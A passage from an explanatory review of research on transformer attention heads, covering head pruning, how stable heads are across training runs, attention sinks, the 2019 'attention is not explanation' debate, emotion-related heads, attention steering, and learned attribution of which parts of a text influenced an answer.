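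The heads whose attention maps are least informative about individual words are thus often the ones a model can do without. But Llama's perplexity nearly tripled while its accuracy fell by only four points, so a head can look redundant on one measure and not on another. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, Chowdhury (2026) removed 729 heads from GPT-2 XL. This improved the model's perplexity on the benchmark used to choose the heads, but it reproduced 91.5% fewer of the memorised passages in the test.

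*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed entire attention layers from five models. Removing up to eight usually lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by less than 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exception was Qwen3 4B on a set of film reviews, where accuracy fell by 0.13 with eight layers removed but by less than 0.04 with sixteen removed. Because results can vary this much, it is risky to conclude from one ablation that a layer is important for sentiment.

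*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) offers two reasons to train many heads even if a model needs few. It argues that many small heads let a layer keep more relations between tokens separate, and that several heads carrying the same valuable relation can reduce noise. If so, a signal for "painful" could be real and useful even though no single head is necessary for it.

### The same model, trained again

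A training run starts from random numbers, and a different start may produce different heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this on 26 small GPT-style architectures. They trained 24 of them 50 times each, varying the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimiser, and whether the model had feed-forward parts. They trained the other two, both versions of GPT-2 small, five times each.

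Head 3 in one run has no special connection to head 3 in another, so the heads have to be matched first. Bali and colleagues chose one run, *m*, as the anchor and fed the same 100 prompts to every model. For each prompt *p*, they unrolled a head's full table of attention weights, *A*, into one long list and compared it with the lists from another run, *n*:

$$s^{(m,n)}_{hh'}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\left(A^{m}_{h}(p),A^{n}_{h'}(p)\right),\qquad S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\max_{h'}\,s^{(m,n)}_{hh'}$$

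The first formula averages the cosine similarity of two heads over the prompts in the set *P*. The second finds the best match for head *h* among the heads *h′* in the same layer of each other run, then averages over those *N* − 1 runs. A score of 1 means every other run has a head with the same attention pattern as *h*.

In a model with 8 layers of 8 heads, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. Other deep architectures were also least stable around the middle layer. When Bali and colleagues allowed heads to be matched with heads in any layer, the scores rose only slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

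Instability in the middle layers is a concern because Llama 3.2 1B began attending to emotion words there, and the heads that did so may differ in another training run. The head that gave 24% of its traced attention to very negative words in the life-story model may also have no close counterpart in another run. Neither possibility follows directly from the scores, since Bali and colleagues used general prompts and did not look at emotion words.

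Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, a variant that keeps a model's weights smaller, also made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models while barely changing their perplexity. Two models can therefore predict text about equally well even if one has more reproducible attention maps.

The residual stream was more stable than the heads in every comparison. Bali and colleagues suggest that this helps explain how runs with different attention patterns produce similar outputs. This is plausible, but they used different similarity measures for the residual stream and the heads, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

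### Could shared sinks inflate the score?

Two heads can have very similar attention tables without agreeing about any word. Suppose both give the start token a weight of 0.8, but one gives the remaining 0.2 to "painful" and the other gives it to "ending". The cosine similarity of these two rows is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2}=0.94$$

Without the start token, it would be 0. Bali and colleagues do not discuss attention sinks, so the claim that sinks raised their scores is only an inference. Still, large sinks are common in other models. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, measured attention from the last token of a prompt in six models with billions of parameters. On average, 63.9% to 79.5% of that attention went to the first token and the last token itself.

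GPT-2 is closer to the models Bali and colleagues trained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that the share of GPT-2's attention going to the start token rises after the early layers and stays high. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers have similar attention maps made up of columns, the pattern that appears when every position attends to the same few tokens.

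If the retrained models behave like this, sinks could account for part of the recovery in the late layers. They would not explain the dip in the middle layers, which would have sinks too, so agreement between heads there might be even lower than 0.70 for ordinary words. The perfect score in layer 1 probably has another cause, such as heads that follow position or match identical tokens, as GPT-2's first-layer heads do. A simple check would be to delete the start token's column, rescale the remaining weights and recompute the scores.

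### Similar timing, different places

Pythia's developers released nine extra training runs for several model sizes, so researchers can follow one kind of head through training. Trott did this for heads that attend to the previous token, using ten English stories and runs of models in four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. In each model, he tracked the highest average weight any head gave to the previous token.

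In all the models, this weight rose sharply at about step 1,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A curve based on the training step alone explained 95% of the variation across models and checkpoints. Larger models started slightly earlier and reached higher weights. The location of the strongest previous-token head was less regular. In Pythia-14M, for example, it was in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Rivière and Trott found the same split for heads that attend to the clue beside an ambiguous word.

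The 95% figure makes the timing result look a little stronger than it is, because any curves that rise once and then level off will look alike. Trott also tracked the best head at each checkpoint, which may not be the same head throughout, and did not test what the heads contribute to predictions. But even this very simple kind of attention did not settle in the same place across runs, so researchers have no reason to expect a head for emotion words to have the same number in each one.

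*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how such differences arise. It analyses a single attention layer that learns to pick out one informative token among noisy ones. All the heads first move together towards the average signal, then separate and align with different features of the signal. Only random differences in the initial parameters or the training updates can separate them, so chance determines which head takes which role. In this model, heads that never specialise properly add noise to the output, and an ordinary softmax can't switch them off. The analysis covers only one layer, so it can't explain why a head ends up in layer 3 or layer 4.

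### One head in one run, five in another

Heads might do the same work in every training run even if their attention patterns vary. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly tested what the heads do in ten runs of Pythia-160m that differ only in random seed. The models' main task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

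For each prompt, they prepared a second one that repeats the other name, which switches the correct answer. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those from the second. If the model then preferred the second prompt's answer, those heads carried the information that decides between the names. They repeated this on 1,000 pairs and counted a set of heads as sufficient if the model switched to the second prompt's answer on more than 90% of them.

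All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate, but the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of prompts in one run and only 23.6% in another. Two runs needed only one head, four needed two, and three needed three. In the remaining run, the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

How the heads shared the task also changed within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 until the end of training, while the success rate of the best head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A record of which head matters most could therefore go out of date even though the model's behaviour stayed almost the same.

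The number of heads depends partly on the 90% threshold, since a set that succeeds on 89% of prompts doesn't count. The contrast between 99.4% and 23.6% doesn't depend on that threshold. A more serious limit for the question of attention is that He and colleagues patched whole outputs, so the ten runs might have similar attention maps but distribute information differently among their value vectors. The task is also about finding a name, and a model might divide the processing of emotion among its heads differently.

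Small samples add to the difficulty. He et al. tested claims that one fewer head would be enough, all of which were false for the sets they examined. When the true success rate was within two percentage points of the threshold, estimates from 100 prompts wrongly supported the claim 38% of the time, and estimates from 2,000 prompts did so 15% of the time. Researchers who find an emotion head using a few dozen sentences may not be able to tell whether another training run lacks one.

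A researcher could repeat the matched-word test with "painful" and "gradual" on all the released Pythia runs of one size. This would directly test, for emotion words, whether every run has a head that separates such pairs and whether these heads are at similar depths.

### The same head in different texts

Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to between 5 and 50 words and found that heads from different training runs became much less alike as the prompts got longer, most of all in the middle layers. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer texts.

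Part of the fall may come from the measure itself. In a GPT-style model, the first token can attend only to itself, so the first row is identical in every table. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, they agree only in that first row, and their cosine similarity for a prompt of *n* tokens is 1/*n*. That gives 0.20 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50, although the heads are equally different in both cases. Comparing each score with the score for randomly paired heads at the same length would show how much of the fall is real.

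Negating a word changes what attention to it contributes. Zhou and colleagues gave models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared two possible answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, attention first moves information from "not" to the word it negates. Attention in the middle layers then carries a combined representation, something like "not amphibian", to the last token. Heads in later layers counteract this by promoting answers that usually go with "amphibian", such as "frog".

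Llama preferred the right answer for 95.2% of prompts without the negation but only 50.5% of prompts with it. When Zhou and colleagues restricted attention in the later layers to the first and current tokens, Llama preferred the right answer for 67.8% of the negated prompts. They started the restriction at the layer that worked best on these same prompts, so the gain may be smaller on new ones. Even so, attention in the middle and late layers can push the answer in opposite directions, and an attention map that highlights "amphibian" in both would not show this.

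A head's role in negation may also depend on the dataset. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found a few heads, including head 11 in layer 5, whose removal made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the study's own prompts. On another dataset, xNot360, removing heads made GPT-2 more sensitive to negation by the same measure.

Reichman and colleagues studied the overall shape of attention and found that it reached further across the text in sarcastic passages than in others, while also concentrating sharply on isolated tokens. Attention was also widely spread in exciting passages, but more local in sad and surprising ones. The passages were not minimal pairs, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a head treats "great" differently when the writer means it sarcastically.

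The signal also varies with the kind of text. In the translation models that Voita and colleagues trained, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects was right 45% of the time on WMT, a standard translation collection, and 77% of the time on film subtitles. The best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time on WMT and 61% on subtitles. They suggest that subjects matter more in subtitles because these contain a more even mix of "I", "you" and third-person subjects. But they trained a separate model on each kind of text, so the difference may reflect what the heads learned rather than how a given head responds to a new kind of text.

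Michel and colleagues kept the model fixed and compared domains. The effect of removing each head in one domain correlated with its effect in another at more than 0.5, and the most important heads tended to be the same. This shows moderate consistency in how important heads are, but doesn't measure whether their attention is consistent. Trott did measure attention, and found that his previous-token scores barely changed from one story to another. A head that follows position can do so in any text, so we can learn little from this about heads that respond to meaning.

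### Differences between architectures

Models such as Solar Open 2 and the largest Qwen3.5 produce no softmax weights in three quarters of their layers. The linear attention in those layers, in its simplest form, adds each token's key and value vector to a running summary *M*:

$$M_i=M_{i-1}+v_ik_i^{\top},\qquad o_i=M_iq_i=\sum_{j\le i}(k_j\cdot q_i)\,v_j$$

The right-hand side looks like ordinary attention, with the match between key and query in place of the weight. But these numbers can be negative or larger than 1, and they don't have to add up to 1, so 0.57 on "painful" would no longer mean a 57% share. Many versions also fade the summary or overwrite parts of it, which changes the numbers again. The softmax layers still have ordinary maps, but the linear layers before them have already moved information between positions, so a high weight on a comma may be even harder to trace back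 to a word.

Sparse attention applies the softmax only to tokens that a separate selector has chosen. A word that the selector leaves out gets no attention, even if it matches the head's query well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads in its sparse model still use the first token as a sink, although nothing forces the selector to include it. The developers tried adding a learnable sink, which absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, so they left the learnable sink out of the final design. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, by contrast, a learnable key with an empty value vector completely replaced the first token as the sink. Analysts can't assume that a model with a built-in sink has no others.

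Models of the same family can also need different numbers of heads for the same task. In a study by He and colleagues, three related models each recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed exactly two heads to do this, while the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models each needed three.

Further training can change a model's attention weights. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* describes a version of GPT-2 trained further to use far fewer attention links. In that version, the start token's share of attention drops sharply after the first three layers and is close to zero from layer 5 onward. Raw weights on "painful" could therefore be much higher than in ordinary GPT-2.

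## Does changing the attention a word receives change the output?

Two training runs can produce models that predict text about equally well but have quite different attention maps. This raises the question of how much a model's output depends on its attention, which researchers first argued about in 2019. Experiments since then suggest that changing attention can change the output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on which words and heads the researchers choose.

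### Shuffled and adversarial weights

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. The paper's networks read each text in both directions and produced one vector per word. A single attention layer then gave each vector a weight and added up the weighted vectors, and a final layer turned the sum into a prediction. People often displayed such weights as a heat map and took the brightest words as the reason for the prediction.

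If large attention weights mark the words that matter to a prediction, those words should also be important by other measures, and moving the attention to different words should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace tested both expectations on film reviews, tweets, news articles, hospital records, and tasks of answering questions or comparing sentences.

"Attention is not Explanation" measured a word's importance by its gradient, with the attention weights held fixed, and by how far the prediction moved when the word was deleted. It compared each of these rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs. On IMDb, a set of long film reviews, τ averaged about 0.30 for deletion and 0.37 for gradients, which means that attention and gradients put a little over two thirds of word pairs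 in the same order. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ for gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which could lower τ. But these words should also lower the agreement between gradients and deletion, and on nearly every dataset those two measures agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

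For the other expectation, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the attention weights among the positions 100 times per text. In one film review, the attention map highlighted "waste" in "what a waste of time", and the model put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. The median shuffle changed that probability by 0.006. They then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights *a* but leave the prediction *ŷ* almost unchanged. For a single set of weights and a yes-or-no task, the search is

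$$\max_{\tilde a}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde a,a)\quad\text{where}\quad |\hat y(\tilde a)-\hat y(a)|\le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the JSD between the original and adversarial weights was close to that maximum. In the review above, the search moved most of the attention from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

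This can happen when the recurrent network spreads the reviewer's verdict over neighbouring words. Suppose an entry for pleasantness is −0.9 at "waste" and −0.8 at "was". Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give −0.89, and swapping them gives −0.81. If the verdict were only at "waste", with 0 at "was", the same swap would change the result from −0.81 to −0.09. Jain and Wallace suspected this kind of mixing, and one of their comparisons supports it. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ between attention weights and gradients on IMDb rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

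Hospital records were a partial exception. Shuffling the attention weights substantially changed the predictions for patients the model had classified as diabetic, probably because a few telltale words determine that classification.

### Erasing the most attended inputs

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more lenient test. They asked only whether a weight identifies an important input to the attention layer, whatever mixture of words that input contains, not whether it identifies an important word.

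Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions by topic and reviews by rating, with five or ten possible classes. The final attention layer weighted sentences in some models and words in others. After training, Serrano and Smith set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed. They then did the same with the weight of a randomly chosen word or sentence.

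Erasing the most attended input usually changed the predicted probabilities more than erasing a random one. But in the models that read sentences with a recurrent network, neither erasure changed the predicted class for 84.2% to 89.6% of the texts, depending on the dataset. This is surprising because attention in these models typically covered ten or fewer sentences. One reason may be that several sentences in a text often support the same class.

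Serrano and Smith then erased inputs one at a time, starting with the largest attention weight, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking of importance should require few erasures. Ranking by attention usually required fewer than a random order, but ranking by gradients often required even fewer. In every model that mixed information between inputs before the attention layer, the texts on which the gradient ranking required fewer erasures outnumbered those on which the attention ranking did by at least 1.6 to 1. Some models kept their original prediction until almost every input was erased.

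Mixing again made a large difference. In models without it, far fewer erasures were enough to change the output, and attention ranked the inputs about as well as gradients did, or better. Overall, the weights predict importance, but noisily, and most reliably when each vector still represents a single word. This result is less negative than the title of Jain and Wallace's paper suggests.

### Could a trained model produce the adversarial weights?

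Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text and inserted them by hand. A trained model computes its attention weights from its parameters, and nobody had shown that one set of parameters could produce adversarial weights for all texts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation can be valid even if another exists. They proposed four tests, on the same kind of recurrent network that Jain and Wallace had used.

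They first retrained the models with equal weights on every word. On the diabetes records, this lowered the F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.775 to 0.706. On one set of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. If a model predicts just as well with equal weights, we would expect shuffling its weights to change little, so that result tells us little about attention in general. They dropped both news datasets from the remaining tests.

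Next, they trained each model from eight random starting points to see how much the weights vary in ordinary training. The weights hardly changed on SST, a set of short film reviews, but varied widely for patients without diabetes. This makes the adversarial weights for those patients look less remarkable.

In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the recurrent network's attention weights on a simpler model that processes each word without context. If the weights identify words that matter for the task, the simpler model should perform better with them.

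The last test trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions while attending to different words. Its training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(a_a\,\Vert\,a_b)$$

Here *a* is the adversary and *b* is the original model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions, KL measures the difference between their attention weights, and λ sets how strongly training rewards a larger KL. On IMDb, one adversary's attention weights diverged from the original's by an average of 0.405, while its F1 was 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902. A model can therefore learn quite different attention weights and predict just as well. But on most datasets, pushing the weights much further apart made the predictions less similar, and by more than the results with handmade weights had suggested.

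The table gives F1 scores for the simpler model with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model did better with the recurrent network's weights than with weights it learned itself. It mostly did poorly with the adversary's weights. The IMDb adversary in this comparison had an F1 of 0.905 when it made its own predictions, but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with that adversary's weights, well below its score with equal weights. Anaemia was the exception, perhaps because a few telltale words make useful weights hard to avoid.

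An adversarially trained recurrent network can learn to move information to whichever positions it attends to, so its attention weights may suit that network without identifying useful words. Ordinary training evidently does give more weight to useful words, which supports reading the weights as a rough guide to which words are informative for the task, but doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether someone wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one.

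### From recurrent networks to transformers

The main models in all three studies were recurrent networks with one or two attention layers, and the tests changed only the final attention layer. Jain and Wallace got similar results with the scaled dot product that transformers use to compute attention logits, but they did not use multiple heads or stacked layers. Serrano and Smith stated that they had not tested multi-head attention or self-attention.

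The argument about mixing applies well to transformers, since every transformer layer also mixes information between positions. The point that different weights can give the same output applies too, as Brunner and colleagues proved for transformer heads.

The numbers from the 2019 models don't carry over to transformers, and neither does the impression that a model can do without attention. In those models, a recurrent network combined the words before attention weighted them, so spreading the attention evenly often hurt performance only slightly. In a transformer, only attention combines the words, and Geva and colleagues found that blocking it can hurt performance badly.

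A small effect is also harder to interpret in a transformer, because other heads or later layers may compensate for the change.

### Raising attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tried to change attention in transformers directly. They suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation collect information from nearby words and make it available later in the text. If so, giving these tokens more attention might help a model use its context.

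They added a constant δ (0.1, 0.5, 1.0 or 2.0) to the attention logit of every such token, in every head and layer, and compared the results with the unmodified model at distances of up to about 100 tokens. In the table, positive numbers mean improvement, and the number of samples is how many times they repeated the test, each time on a new random selection of Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Samples | Effect in percentage points |
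|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement, +0.33 at best |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm at every value of δ, −5.03 at worst |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | From +2.82 to −1.53, about zero overall |

OPT improved by an average of 1.6 points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at distances of 40 to 90. Dangal and Shakya call the harm in LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary because they had only two samples. Another reason for caution is that the largest harm came with the weakest bias, 0.1, which raises a function word's attention relative to a content word by only 11%. A real effect of attention would normally grow with the bias.

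Dangal and Shakya checked that the bias moved attention. With δ at 2.0, average attention to function words five tokens back rose by 16% in OPT (from 0.0113 to 0.0131) and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B (from 0.0112 to 0.0139). They did not check this at longer distances or with smaller biases, so the bias may have moved less attention in the cases where they found no benefit.

The increase is also oddly small. A bias of 2.0 multiplies the weight on a function word, relative to a content word, by 7.4. Function words' share of all attention would rise by only 16% to 24% only if they already held roughly four fifths of it, which is unlikely in models where the first token usually takes a large part. The starting value for OPT, 0.0113, equals the average weight on *all* tokens five positions back in an earlier experiment in the same paper. The check may therefore have averaged over function words that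 gained attention and content words that lost it, in which case the real shift was larger than reported.

The outcome measure is a more serious problem. Dangal and Shakya report changes in "degradation", which they define earlier in the paper as the fall in attention with distance and do not redefine for this test. If the term means the same thing here, the test measured attention rather than the model's predictions, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence about the model's behaviour.

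Their other evidence against attention is a memory test. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials, LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5% and GPT-2 in 10.0%. Attention at that distance had fallen by 81.7% in OPT, 89.7% in LLaMA and 91.8% in GPT-2, so the models that kept more attention also did better on the test. Dangal and Shakya mistakenly write that the difference between OPT and LLaMA runs opposite to what the models' attention curves would predict. Three models that differ in many ways can't establish a link between attention and memory, but these results don't count against one. OPT and LLaMA also did better at longer distances even as attention fell, which is better evidence for Dangal and Shakya's view, although the spacing between the facts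 changed too.

Inserting commas had clearer effects. Dangal and Shakya put them between content words, as a rough way to mark clause boundaries, and this disturbed GPT-2's predictions much less than inserting random content words did. At 80 tokens, the probability of the right word fell by 0.007 with commas and by 0.029 with random words. Part of this difference may come from position, because the random words were also inserted at random places. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a comma adds a position where information can collect, whereas a bias only increases attention to positions whose content is already fixed. This is plausible for the commas but not quite right for the bias, which acts in every layer and so also changes what function words collect.

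Dangal and Shakya's results support the claim that giving all function words extra attention in all heads at once doesn't reliably help small models. This is narrower than their conclusion that average attention mostly describes what a model does without determining it. The extra attention also takes attention away from content words and affects heads that don't relay information. None of the experiments used emotion words, for which the value vector carries more of the relevant meaning.

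### Removing heads that carry emotion

The experiments in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* concerned emotion, but they changed the outputs of attention heads and did not examine the attention weights. The researchers gave LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct short descriptions of everyday events, with no explicit emotion words, and told it to reply in anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each layer, they averaged the last token's residual-stream vectors for each emotion, then subtracted the average over all six emotions to get one direction per emotion.

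They then set each head's output to zero in turn and measured how much the last token's vector moved back along the emotion's direction. On new descriptions, they removed the top-ranked heads from every layer at once. The emotion score, summed over the layers, dropped steeply as they removed the first few heads per layer and then levelled off. Removing randomly chosen heads had little effect.

Removing even a few heads per layer removes many in total. The model has 28 layers of 24 heads, so removing one per layer removes 28, and the largest test removed eight per layer, a third of all heads. Also, the score measures an internal direction, so we can't tell from the drop how much less angry the model's replies would sound.

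The contrast with random heads was much weaker in a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With one head removed per layer, the score fell by an average of 107 for the chosen heads and 129 for random ones. With eight removed per layer, it fell by 512 and 323. The chosen heads therefore mattered more when many were removed, but much of the damage seems to come from removing heads in general. The contrast was far clearer for neurons in the feed-forward parts. Removing the two top-ranked neurons per layer lowered the score by 71 to 200, depending on the emotion, compared with 0.27 for random neurons.

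These results show that some heads matter for emotion, but not that their attention weights reveal emotion. Setting a head's output to zero removes the effects of its attention weights and value vectors together, so the score could fall just as much even if the head gave equal weight to "anger" and "happiness" in the instruction. Patching the attention outputs, as Tak and colleagues did, doesn't separate the two effects either.

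The researchers also added emotional content to the outputs of the chosen heads, without instructing the model to be emotional. In Qwen, adding it to one head per layer raised the score by 17 to 112, compared with about 1 for random heads. By combining heads and neurons, they got LLaMA to express the intended emotion in 99.65% of replies, according to GPT-4o-mini. This shows that the model can use emotional content added at these heads and neurons. The sets of heads for different emotions overlapped much more than the sets of neurons did (0.45 compared with 0.06), which would fit the idea that many of the same heads carry whichever emotion is present.

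### Steering a model through attention

The best evidence that attention weights affect output comes from methods that steer a model by raising its attention to chosen words. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) introduced an early one, PASTA. In selected heads, PASTA reduces attention to everything except the chosen text by adding ln α, for some α between 0 and 1, to the logits of all other tokens. In the earlier example where "painful" had a weight of 0.57, an α of 0.01 would raise that weight to 0.99.

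In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) used almost the same intervention as Dangal and Shakya, a constant bias in every head and layer, but applied it to the user's instruction. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, including some that asked for a particular emotion. The method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including a plain instruction, PASTA and several ways of changing the model's hidden states. A uniform bias can therefore work when it favours text the task depends on.

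Guardieiro and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the instruction and the rest of the prompt compete to determine the next step. A bias of *B* multiplies the instruction's influence relative to the rest by *e*<sup>*B*</sup>, so the rest needs a much stronger influence to override it. A bias that is too large also suppresses details the language model needs, such as the question it should answer. They suggest this is why SpotLight, a method that raises the instruction's share of attention towards a fixed target, produced less relevant text.

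Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, changed the key vectors of the highlighted words instead. In simplified form, the new key and the resulting change in the logit are

$$k'_j=k_j+g\,P k_j,\qquad s'_{ij}-s_{ij}=\frac{g\,q_i\cdot P k_j}{\sqrt d}$$

*P* picks out the part of a key that lies along certain directions, and *g* sets how much to enlarge it. To find the directions, Li and colleagues compared keys for the same text when it was relevant to a question and when it wasn't. They changed only the heads whose keys differed most between the two cases. The edit doesn't change the value vectors in that layer, so it directly changes only how much attention the highlighted words get.

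In one task, the model reads an old fact and a newer one that contradicts it, then must answer a question with the newer fact. In another, it must identify a person's occupation from a biography, and in a third, it must rewrite a biography with "they" in place of "he" and "she". The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Conflicting facts | Occupation | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
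| No steering | 45.0 | 79.8 | 90.5 |
| Asterisks around the text | 57.7 | 82.9 | 93.9 |
| PASTA | 97.2 | 89.6 | 94.6 |
| Learned directions, selected heads | 99.0 | 91.0 | 93.3 |
| Random directions, selected heads | 95.0 | 86.6 | 88.7 |
| Random directions, all heads | 86.1 | 71.8 | 37.0 |

The increase from 45.0 to 99.0 is far larger than any change in the function-word experiment, and it required no retraining. The two bottom rows suggest why other attempts have failed. With random directions, the pronoun task score was 88.7 when the edit was restricted to selected heads, but 37.0 when it was applied to all heads. Random directions in all heads still nearly doubled the score for conflicting facts. On average, a random *P* enlarges the existing match between query and key, so it strengthens attention wherever that match is positive. This crude boost is often enough for choosing between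 two facts.

Increasing the attention that text receives does not always improve a model's answers. Li and colleagues gave Qwen 30 passages, one of which contained the answer. When that passage was in the middle, highlighting the middle passages could improve Qwen's answers. Highlighting all 30 helped little in those cases and sometimes made the answers worse, because the model can't give every passage a larger share of its attention at once. PASTA generally lowered accuracy on this task.

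These experiments show that attention weights can have a large effect on the output, but not that the weights a model normally computes reveal meaning, because in each case a person decided which words were important.

### Learning which heads to trust

Steering requires knowing beforehand which words matter. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) instead used a model's ordinary attention weights to find the parts of a text that had influenced its answer. They accepted the 2019 criticism that attention is often unreliable as an explanation, but suspected that much of the problem came from averaging the weights across attention heads.

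In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini had to find the length of the shortest field goal in a report on an American football game. When it listed the kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to those three numbers in the report. Other heads attended to apparently unrelated words, and the token with the highest average score across all heads had no obvious connection to the answer.

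Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient θ for each head *h*. The score of a source *s*, which can be a word or a sentence, is

$$\tau_s=\sum_h\theta_h\,A_h(s)$$

*A* is the head's total attention to the tokens in *s*, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Suppose one head gives "painful" 0.57 and "The" 0.21, while a less useful head gives them 0.05 and 0.80. Averaging the two heads gives "The" about 0.51 and "painful" 0.31. Adding them with coefficients of 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second gives "painful" 0.58 and "The" 0.29.

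To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the model 32 times on each of 2,000 examples. In each run, they hid a random selection of the tokens (half, on average) from all heads in the model and recorded how the probability of the original answer changed. They then chose the coefficients that best predicted these changes from the attention weights. Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

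AT2's scores were judged by how much less likely the answer became when the five highest-scoring sources were removed, and by how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 did about as well as methods that make many separate removals for every new answer, and consistently better than gradients and average attention. The gap was especially large for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself, so they seem to reflect something fairly stable about each head. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages also improved the models' answers to questions that require combining information from two passages.

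This is a strong reply to the claim that attention can't explain a model's behaviour. In these models, the attention weights contain enough information to predict which parts of a text matter for an answer. But Cohen-Wang and colleagues couldn't make those predictions from the raw weights alone. They needed tens of thousands of interventions to learn how far to trust each head. Even then, a high score shows that a source influenced the answer, not how the model interpreted it.

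The coefficients also have to be learned separately for each model. The largest were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and a version of Qwen trained to reason.
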